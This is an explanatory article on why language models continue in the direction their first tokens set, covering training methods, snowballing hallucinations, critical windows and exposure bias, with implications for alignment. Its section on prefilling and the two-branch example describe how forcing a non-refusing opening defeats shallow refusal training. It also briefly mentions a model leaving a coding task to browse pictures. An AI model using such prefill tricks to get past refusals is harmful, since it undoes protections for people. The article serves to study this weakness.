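# Why language models continue what their first tokens begin, and what this means for alignment training

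## How a language model is trained and how it writes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To make it write, a program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The start of a response therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it. Models tend to continue in the direction their opening sets. A response that opens as a refusal usually goes on refusing, and one that opens with a wrong answer often goes on to justify it. Alignment training refers to the later stages of training, in which developers make a model helpful and get it to decline harmful requests. Because of this tendency to follow the opening, alignment training that changes how responses begin can look thorough while changing little else.

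### Tokens and the probability of a response

The pieces are called tokens, and they are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network computes a score for each word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Real vocabularies are far larger, but the calculation is the same. A model that writes one token at a time, predicting each from all the tokens before it, is called autoregressive. The prefix is the part of the response already written when the model predicts the next token.

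Although the network predicts only one token at a time, its predictions together fix the probability of every complete response. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the response. The chain rule of probability gives

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

A three-token response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18 if its first token has probability 0.5, its second has probability 0.4 given the first, and its third has probability 0.9 given the first two. Training uses the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per token.

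The factorization holds for any distribution over texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) conclude in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that some next-token predictor can therefore reproduce any such distribution exactly, provided the network is expressive enough. That includes distributions over texts in which the writer makes a mistake, notices it and takes it back. So writing one token at a time does not by itself force a model to stay with a bad beginning, and models that often do so must have learned to.

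A decoding method then picks a token from each distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as so predictable that it is dull. Most systems instead sample, drawing a token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. With sampling, the same prompt can get different openings on different runs, and the first token is sometimes an unlikely one. The model then predicts the next token from the prompt and that first token. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may give "Charles" a high probability. Once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the likely continuation, but a different first name would have led to a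 different continuation.

### Learning from text that already exists

A language model is trained on a very large body of text. At each position the network predicts the next token, and its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.02 when that probability is 0.98, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Next-token training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average loss. Xiao and Zhu (2025) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that this is the same as making the training text as probable as possible under the model.

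The adjustment follows the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce the loss. Each token of the training text contributes its own gradient, and the training algorithm takes many small steps along the combined gradient. A token with a gradient near zero barely changes the parameters.

This first and largest stage produces a base model, which has learned from billions or trillions of tokens how texts continue. It will continue almost any text, such as an essay, a program or a quarrel. It has not yet been trained to answer questions or refuse requests.

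During this training, the network predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, never from its own output. The training program computes the loss for each prediction, then discards the prediction and uses the true token as input for the next one, a method called teacher forcing. For example, if the text is "So long and thanks for all the fish" and the model gives most of its probability to "your" after "for", it still makes its next prediction from "So long and thanks for all".

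During generation, the model has no such supply of correct tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing the two procedures because people call both "next-token prediction". Under teacher forcing, the prefix is a piece of the reference text, whereas in generation it is whatever the model has sampled so far, including tokens that no careful writer would have chosen. A base model's training text contains human errors and human corrections of them, but no prefixes made of the model's own mistakes.

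The model also cannot delete anything, because standard generation only appends. A model can write that its previous sentence was wrong, but that sentence stays in the input and still influences later predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that backtracking, which people do constantly when they plan, is not explicitly built into today's language models. An outside program can add it by checking the output, erasing part of it, and restarting the model from an earlier point.

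### From base model to aligned model

Developers turn a base model into an aligned model, one that is helpful and refuses harmful requests, by training it further. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is more next-token training on example responses that people have written or chosen. In the usual form, which Xiao and Zhu describe, the loss covers only the tokens of the response, not those of the prompt. The datasets are small compared with those of the first stage, often tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. For safety, an example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Since SFT also uses teacher forcing, the tenth token of that refusal always follows nine tokens of refusal. Ordinary SFT on refusals therefore contains no examples in which the response starts to comply and then has to stop.

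Many developers then train the model on human preferences. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF, the method in its title, as one of a family of preference methods. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on responses it samples itself, and raises the probability of those that earn more reward. In RLHF the reward comes indirectly from people. The model writes several responses to each prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. RL then trains the language model using those scores as the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this method to GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, and produced the InstructGPT models. In RLHF the model does train on prefixes it wrote itself, but only on those it happens to write. If it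 almost never starts to comply with a harmful request, training will almost never show it how to stop complying once it has started.

RLHF usually includes a brake, so that the model does not drift far from where it started in pursuit of reward. The brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over the next token it is

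KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as p puts weight on tokens that q considers unlikely. The order matters, as KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ. Besides serving as a penalty, the measure lets researchers compare an aligned model with its base model position by position and see where in a response the two part ways.

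*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model or RL. The derivation, which Xiao and Zhu set out in full, starts from the RLHF objective: reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model p₀, where a larger β keeps the model closer to p₀. The optimal solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving this formula for the reward gives β · log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the comparison involves only the model and its reference.

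The resulting loss needs nothing but pairs of responses. In the notation of Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, r is a refusal, h is a harmful response to the same prompt, and the base model serves as the reference:

loss = − log σ( β · { log [ p(r | x) / p₀(r | x) ] − log [ p(h | x) / p₀(h | x) ] } )

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful response, with each measured against the base model. By the chain rule, both logarithms are sums over tokens, and the loss depends only on the totals. Doubling the probability of the refusal's first token therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling that of its fiftieth. DPO trains the model to prefer one whole response over another but doesn't specify which tokens should express that preference.

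### Writing the beginning for the model

Prefilling means writing the first tokens of a model's response for it and letting it continue. (Engineers also use the word for the phase in which a model processes its prompt.) It began as a convenience. Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for getting output in a fixed data format, skipping introductory remarks and keeping a character consistent in role-play. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from the 4.6 generation on reject requests that end in a partly written response, though earlier models still accept them. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can still prefill its responses.

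Prefilling is useful for research because the experimenter chooses how a response begins and the model writes the rest. The network's input doesn't label who wrote each token, so the same prefix leads to the same next-token prediction whether the model sampled it or an experimenter typed it. Experimenters can therefore study continuations that the model would almost never reach by itself.

### An example with two branches

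The following example is constructed, and its numbers describe no actual model. Suppose a base model receives a harmful request and starts to refuse with probability 0.3. A response that starts as a refusal also ends as one with probability 0.98. Any other response ends as a refusal with probability 0.02. The share of responses that end as refusals is then

0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.308

or 30.8%. Now let alignment training raise the probability of a refusing start to 0.99 and touch nothing else. The share becomes 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02, or 97.0%. Anyone who tests the model by sending it harmful requests and counting refusals will find it transformed. But if a tester prefills a start that is not a refusal, 2% of the responses end as refusals, precisely as before training.

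A different kind of training could reach the same 97.0% refusal rate. It might leave the probability of a refusing start at 0.3 and teach the model to switch to refusing partway through, so that a response with a non-refusing start ends as a refusal with probability 0.966.

| | Base model | Training changes only the start | Training changes only what follows a bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a refusing start | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
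| Refusing start ends as a refusal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Other start ends as a refusal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.966 |
| Responses that end as refusals | 30.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| The same, with a non-refusing start forced | 2% | 2% | 96.6% |

In ordinary use, the two trained models refuse equally often, and they differ only when the start of the response is forced. So training can change a model's behaviour greatly without changing any prediction after the opening. The KL divergence between the model with the retrained start and its base model is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.3) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.7), or about 1.14, for the choice of how to start, and zero at every later position. Researchers call alignment shallow when it changes a model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens.

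Real responses can start in thousands of ways, some of which neither refuse nor comply, and 0.98 and 0.02 each summarize a long run of separate predictions. Still, the example lets us define two terms precisely. Persistence is a model's tendency to continue in the direction its prefix has set. Here it is visible in the gap between 0.98 and 0.02. If both numbers were 0.5, the start would not help us predict the end. Recovery is leaving a wrong or harmful direction after the prefix has begun it. The base model and the model with the retrained start both recover in 2% of cases. Persistence does harm when the beginning is bad, but without it a model could not keep to a topic or finish an argument.

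Three questions about persistence are easy to confuse. The first is why it arises. Models learn from mostly coherent text, which would be enough to make a good predictor expect a text to continue as it began, but teacher forcing may also contribute. The second is where in a response alignment training changes the model's predictions. Measurements at each position can answer this for a given model, but they don't explain why the model persists. The third is whether training can teach a model to recover from a bad beginning. Even if the usual methods leave later predictions unchanged, an objective that starts the model from bad beginnings and rewards it for departing from them might work better.

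## A model's own words as evidence: errors that build on a first answer

A language model can continue as it began even when it is predicting well. Text comes in many kinds, such as recipes, court rulings, sound proofs, botched proofs, refusals and helpful replies. The opening of a text rarely shows for certain which kind it is, but each further word narrows the possibilities. Next-token training rewards accurate prediction, and to predict accurately a network has to infer from the prefix what kind of text it is continuing, then predict more of the same.

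### How a prefix settles the kind of text

Suppose two kinds of text, A and B, are equally common. At every position, a technical term appears with probability 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B, regardless of what came before. By Bayes' rule, each technical term multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.6/0.2 = 3. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 3, 9, 27 and 81 to 1 after one, two, three and four terms in a row. The probability of A therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.75, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99.

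The best prediction for the next position averages the probabilities under the two kinds of text, weighted by how probable each kind now is. At the start, the chance of a technical term is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. After one term it is 0.50, after two 0.56, and after four almost 0.60. Within either kind, no token influences the next, so each term makes another more likely only because it is evidence of which kind of text this is.

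The same arithmetic shows how the odds can shift back toward B. A position without a technical term has probability 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B, so it only halves the odds of A. After four terms in a row, it takes seven positions without one to make B more likely. A single word can be enough if it is much rarer in A than in B. For example, a word with probability 0.2 in B and 0.001 in A divides the odds of A by 200.

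When a model writes text, it draws the first token at random and then continues with the kind of text that token indicates. This does no harm with stories, because half come out as A and half as B, as in the training text. It can cause errors when the correct kind of text depends on a fact that the random choice cannot change, such as whether a number is prime.

### When a model's choices count as observations

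*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many records of this, but the records leave out what the expert knew. As long as the model only watches the expert, it predicts the prize's location perfectly, because if the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1.

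When the model chooses a box itself, it picks box 1 with probability one half, because half of the experts in its records opened box 1. It then predicts with certainty that the box it chose holds the prize, because the opened box held the prize in every record, but the correct probability is one half.

Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. The model's inference is

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

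where the sum runs over both possible places of the prize. For θ = 1 and a = 1 this gives 1 × 0.5 / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1. The factor P(a | θ) describes someone who chose the box because of where the prize was. The model chose without knowing, so the factor should drop out, which leaves P(θ) = 0.5. In the language of causal inference, the model should treat its own action as an intervention and only outside events as observations. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion.

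They also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, are multiplied by (0.6/0.1) × (0.25/0.75) = 2, despite the loss. If the model ignores its own pull, the odds correctly fall to a third of their previous value. In simulated runs of twenty pulls, two of the three runs with the mistaken inference mostly repeated a wrong arm, while all three with the correct inference ended up mainly pulling the best one.

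For a language model, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions, but standard prediction conditions on both in the same way. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction to tacos, and says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. They expect little harm when the prompt already reveals what the human writers would have known, and much more when the prompt is ambiguous.

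Strictly speaking, their argument is about hidden information, but a hard question can create a similar situation even when nothing is hidden. The digits of a number determine whether it is prime, but if the network cannot work that out before it writes its first token, its "no" is a guess. But in its training text, most people who answered "no" had a reason and went on to give it.

### Snowballing errors in 2023 and 2024

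*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always was. Another asked whether a US senator from a given state had ever attended a given college, and none had. The third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one particular city to another, which was never possible. A model that answers wrongly may then support its answer with a specific false claim that is easy to check, such as a factorization, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list.

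GPT-4 began its answers with "yes" or "no" 95.67% of the time, and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, did so 98.40% of the time. Many of these first words were wrong, and an explanation always followed. GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime and gave the factors 3 and 3,577, whose product is 10,731. When asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it answered no. Zhang and colleagues call a false claim "snowballed" if the model makes it in support of an earlier error but rejects it when asked about it separately.

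An expanded conference version, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), added an open model, Llama-2-70B-chat, and repeated the tests on newer releases of the other two models. The percentages below are averages over the three question sets.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers backed by a claim the model rejected separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 60% | 67% |
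| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% | 93% |

The prime number questions are the weakest part of this evidence. Every proposed factor was false, so the right reply to every check was "no", and a model that leans towards "no" on such questions would score well without knowing the answers. GPT-4 did lean that way in March 2024, when it said the number was not prime in 494 of 500 cases. The flight questions are more convincing because GPT-4 gave opposite answers at the two steps. In 2023 it wrongly said "yes" to 442 of the 500 route questions, and in 417 of those cases it then rejected a flight from its own route.

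Zhang and colleagues point out that people often say yes or no first and explain afterwards, so models trained on human text also answer before they have worked anything out. They also cite theoretical results that, on standard assumptions about computational complexity, a network of this type cannot solve large primality or route-finding problems in the single pass that produces one token, so a model that answers such a problem in its first token has to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because training and most benchmarks reward a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

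Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rate to 9.4% for GPT-3.5 and 3.9% for GPT-4. This is the closest the study comes to a controlled test, since the question stays the same and only the early commitment is removed. The study did not force the first word to be "yes" or "no" and compare what followed. Most of the remaining errors (123 of 141 for GPT-3.5 and 55 of 58 for GPT-4) still snowballed, but from a false step in the reasoning.

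The step-by-step instruction was also unreliable. It gave mixed results on Llama-2, and when Zhang and colleagues put three of the problems in each question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 again got more than half wrong even with the instruction. Sampling at higher temperatures made little difference. Beam search, a decoding method that extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, didn't help much either. With ten candidates, Llama-2's average error rate stayed at 67%.

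### What newer models do

Later studies use other questions, and some control the comparison better. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked models to name people who fit a description, such as a politician born in New York City. They kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separate questions. In their example, the model answers Hillary Clinton, though it can say elsewhere that she was born in Chicago. They then let the model continue from just after its answer and counted how often it took the answer back. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters took back 11% to 26% of these answers. On a second set of questions, which asked for the child of a given parent, the range was 1.5% to 15%.

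To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to tell true answers from false ones on unrelated quiz questions. Applied just after a model answered, the probe predicted poorly whether the answer was correct but predicted well whether the model would retract it. They then shifted the activations at the answer's last token. Shifting them towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, and shifting them towards "true" brought retractions close to zero. This fits the inference account well. After writing a name, the network continues as if the text were one where that name is right, regardless of what it would output about the person in another conversation.

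Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one condition the error stood in the user's message, and in the other it stood in a prefilled start to the model's own response. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reaches the right answer 90% of the time after a user's error and 32% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 64%, the relative drop in accuracy. Fourteen open models that do not reason at length before answering had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model of 2025, had one of 41.4%. Ignorance cannot explain the gap, because some of the errors were as simple as claiming that one plus one is three.

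Appending the word "Wait" to the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%. Writers seldom put "Wait" after a statement they stand by, so, unlike most tokens, it immediately makes a correction more likely than text that builds on the error.

These errors were planted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves in mathematics and factual writing, and showed them to the same models as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Zhang and colleagues had found far higher rates, but they asked about one simple claim at a time, on questions designed to be easy to check. So in ordinary use, a model would probably not catch most of its uncorrected mistakes merely by seeing them presented as someone else's. Some reflect missing knowledge, and the model may catch others only if asked a more pointed question.

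Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so they don't commit to a yes or no too early. Yang and Jia note that models trained to reason at length also retract often. Order still matters when a prompt makes a model answer before it reasons. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a prompt that had improved a model's answers stopped helping once the model had to state its conclusion first.

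Reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the reasoning is also a prefix that the model continues. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model had to pick the right statement about an image. Making it answer before explaining changed 39 of 500 answers, of which 29 went from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong. When the model explained first, its discussion of a plausible wrong option had led it to choose that option. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a related pattern in a small reasoning model, whose later steps attend to earlier false ones.

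Errors also carry over from one answer to the next. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and checked the sources the models cited. On questions about law, research and medicine, the share of unsupported claims rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own mistakes. That is plausible, but a model that lacks a fact may invent the same reference twice independently, and follow-up questions may be harder. In programming conversations, the share of unsupported claims fell from turn to turn, apparently because the requests became narrower.

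### How early the outcome is settled

In the yes-or-no questions, the model appears to commit at its first token. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a general theory of when commitment happens. The basic experiment deletes everything after some point in a finished text and has the model write the rest again. If the text is a story about a cat, the new version will still be about a cat when the cut is near the end, but it may be about a dog when the cut comes before the cat first appears. A critical window is a short stretch of text over which moving the cut later changes the result from a broader mix of stories to cat stories alone.

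The theorem measures differences by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Take cat stories as the narrow group and pet stories as the wider one. Suppose that at a given cut two conditions hold:

- The prefixes of cat stories lie within distance ε of the prefixes of pet stories in general.
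- The prefixes of pet stories lie at least 1 − ε² away from those of all other texts.

If the model then continues from a cat story's prefix, the distance between what it writes and pet stories in general is at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the total weight of all other texts divided by that of pet stories. For ε = 0.05 and W = 1, the bound is about 0.085. The prefix has settled that the story is about a pet, but not which pet.

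The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but the theorem can't be used to locate a window until someone specifies how the kinds of text differ. Li and colleagues give two examples. Refusals and harmful answers differ from the first few tokens, so the window comes at the very start. In an Anthropic demonstration, Claude broke off a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone, and the window opened only when the model first turned to the pictures.

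A third case treats solving a mathematics problem as a random walk. A strong solver steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window's length is proportional to 1/Δ². For ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, about 495 steps are enough to tell the strong solver from the weak one almost perfectly, however long the walk continues. With Δ = 0.2, about 124 steps are enough.

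Li and colleagues cut off the written reasoning of three open models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, at successive points and had the model continue 100 times from each cut. They used 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On MATH, a set of competition problems, such jumps occurred in 42.2% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5. Responses with a jump were less accurate, by 36 to 46 percentage points on MATH. This may be because the questions were harder rather than because sudden commitment causes errors, since a jump can only occur when the model was unsure beforehand, and models are unsure mostly on questions they find hard.

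In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how single tokens affect a model's final answer. They had GPT-3.5 write one response to each question by greedy decoding. At every position in the response, they substituted each alternative token that the model gave at least 5% probability, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. This gives a distribution over final answers at every token of the original response, and a statistical test finds where that distribution shifts abruptly. The method takes about a million tokens per response, so they analyzed only about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

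In one example, the question depended on identifying an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". The likely outcome then shifted sharply to Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and the model's next step made another false claim about her. Confidence in the final answer rose from around 40% at the first token to close to 100% at the last. Other decisive tokens look trivial. In a problem about electricity use, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

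The frequency of such shifts varies by task. At least one occurred in 63% of responses on a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% on a broad knowledge exam, 27% to 32% on mathematics and multi-step factual questions, and none on a simple coin-flipping puzzle. Many occurred in the middle of the response. On three tasks, a large number occurred near the end, in some cases not until the model first wrote down its answer.

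The inference account fits both abrupt and gradual shifts. A token that is common in one kind of text and almost absent from the other shows which kind the model is continuing in one step, while tokens like the technical terms at the start of this section do so gradually. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found both patterns in puzzles with several correct solutions. It cut each model's reasoning at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 16 continuations from each point. Commitment to the final solution grew over much of the reasoning, with a distinct jump when the model first tried a value instead of deducing one.

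## What training on correct text leaves unlearned

A model that has just written a wrong factor or name has to continue from its own mistake, which it never practised under teacher forcing. Exposure bias is the term for this mismatch between training and generation. Teacher forcing can also cause a failure before the model has made any mistake. In some tasks, the true prefix makes every prediction easy except the one that decides the answer, and the model never learns that one.

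### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar prefixes

The concern comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task, such as steering a car, from records of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. If the program later steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position the expert never reached. The program has no examples for that position, so its next action may be worse.

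In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put an upper limit on the program's expected number of errors. Let ε be its average error per step in situations the expert reached, and T the number of steps. If mistakes never made later steps harder, the expected total would be Tε. In the worst case, one mistake leads to an error at every later step. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε each time, and can lead to up to T errors, so the expected total can reach T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two totals are 0.1 and 10 errors.

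In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues raised the problem for neural networks that generate sequences. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, sometimes replaces a true token in the training input with the model's own prediction. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) formalised the link to imitation learning by treating the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and teacher forcing as behaviour cloning with a particular loss.

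They also proposed a way to measure the damage. It needs an oracle, a distribution that stands in for the correct next-token probabilities. At each position, one computes the KL divergence between the oracle's prediction and the model's. Let C be the sum of these divergences over a text when the prefixes come from correct text, and M the sum when the model wrote the prefixes itself. The excess accumulated error is

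100% × (M − C) / C

A value of zero means that the model predicts as well from its own prefixes as from correct ones, and 50% means that its error is 50% higher with its own prefixes.

Arora and colleagues gave a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue them up to a length of 512 tokens. Their oracle was a GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia.

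| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error | Four-token sequences that are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, five candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

In the human-written originals, about 3% of four-token sequences were repeats. The excess grew almost in proportion to the length of the text. Average loss on correct text, the usual measure of a language model, did little to predict it. That loss correlated at 0.9997 with the error on correct prefixes but at only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes.

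The table fits poorly with the idea that random errors build up. Sampling at temperature 1.2 picks unlikely tokens most often, yet it has the lowest excess. Greedy decoding and beam search, which tend to fall into loops, have the highest. All four rows use the same network, so the differences between them come from the decoding method. The oracle is also a weak point, since it is another language model trained by teacher forcing and may be a poor guide to what should follow a page of repetition.

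### How well models recover from damaged text

An earlier experiment found much less harm. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue prefixes from real articles and prefixes it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the real prefixes should have led to clearly better text, and their advantage should have grown with prefix length. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the advantage was about 1% or less, and it did not grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters, who scored passages from 0 to 5 without seeing the prefix first, gave an average quality score of 3.61 to continuations of 60 real tokens and 3.59 to continuations of 60 model-written tokens.

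He and colleagues then shuffled the words in the real prefixes. The BLEU score of the next 20 tokens, which measures their overlap with reference texts, fell by 6% to 10%. The drop shrank as the model wrote further, an effect they call self-recovery.

He and colleagues also use a toy model that writes two letters to explain why next-token training may limit the problem. In the true data, half of texts start with A and half with B, but the model starts with A 90% of the time. It predicts the second letter perfectly after B, but its prediction after A is off by 0.4. Its average error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on true prefixes and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on prefixes it writes itself, which is 1.8 times as much. He and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a model. A model that predicts better after B has probably seen more texts that start with B, so it should also start with B more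 often. In general, a model that samples from its own distribution mostly writes prefixes that were common in training. This does not hold for greedy decoding, which can lead to text no person would write.

The two studies still disagree about ordinary sampling, where one found an excess of 39% and the other a difference of about 1%. This is likely partly because the passages in the later study were long, at up to 512 tokens. The choice of measure is another likely reason, because KL divergence rises steeply when the model gives almost no probability to a token that is plausible under the oracle, whereas word-overlap scores barely change.

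Self-recovery from shuffled words is also much easier than recovery from a wrong or harmful direction. Shuffled words don't suggest any other coherent kind of text, so a few fluent sentences are enough to outweigh them, whereas a false claim in good prose suggests a text in which the claim is true. The experiment didn't measure whether the continuation was correct. A model can therefore regain its fluency within a few dozen tokens and still leave most of its wrong answers uncorrected, as the models Yang and Jia tested did.

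Recent measurements come mostly from distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Students trained on fixed texts accumulated more error when continuing their own prefixes than when continuing training prefixes, and the gap widened as the response went on. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) reduced exposure bias in small text models without training them on their own output. It did this by making the student's intermediate layers match the teacher's, in addition to its final predictions. For a student with 120 million parameters, this raised the average score for overlap with reference answers from 17.2 under standard distillation to 21.1, compared with 21.3 for the best method that did train on the student's own output.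 So training a model on its own output helps, but other methods can achieve much of the same gain.

The student models in both studies had at most about two billion parameters. Large commercial models also go through reinforcement learning on responses they sample themselves, so exposure bias in the strict sense affects only part of their training, though it applies fully to supervised fine-tuning. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that supervised fine-tuning treats every earlier step as correct, so a model that makes an error continues as if the error were correct. This is a position paper and reports no new measurements, but its argument agrees with the results on models' own errors in the previous section.

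### Must long responses fail?

The best-known argument from compounding errors comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In 2023 he argued that if each token is wrong with probability e, a response of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. On this view, autoregressive models can't produce long correct outputs, however good they are at short ones.

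According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, the formula requires that there be exactly one right response and that the probability of an error after a correct prefix be about the same at every position. The formula then follows from the chain rule, even if the errors are not independent. The errors must be independent if e is instead the average error rate over all the tokens a model writes, including those that follow an earlier error. Suppose errors come in runs, so that a 100-token response consists of ten blocks of ten tokens, each entirely wrong with probability 0.01 and otherwise entirely right. The average token is wrong 1% of the time, but 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the responses contain no error.

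The other conditions rarely hold either. Most requests have many good answers, and a response can contain a mistake and correct it a few lines later. Error rates also differ greatly from token to token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build their reply to LeCun on this last point. They divide the n tokens of a response into k key tokens, such as facts and logical turns, and n − k others that grammar and context largely determine. The probability that everything is right becomes

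(1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They cite studies that put the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%. In one of these, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. If a 1,000-token response has 90 key tokens, and key tokens are wrong 1% of the time and the others 0.01% of the time, the formula gives a 37% chance that the whole response is correct. LeCun's formula gives 0.004% if every token has the 1% error rate.

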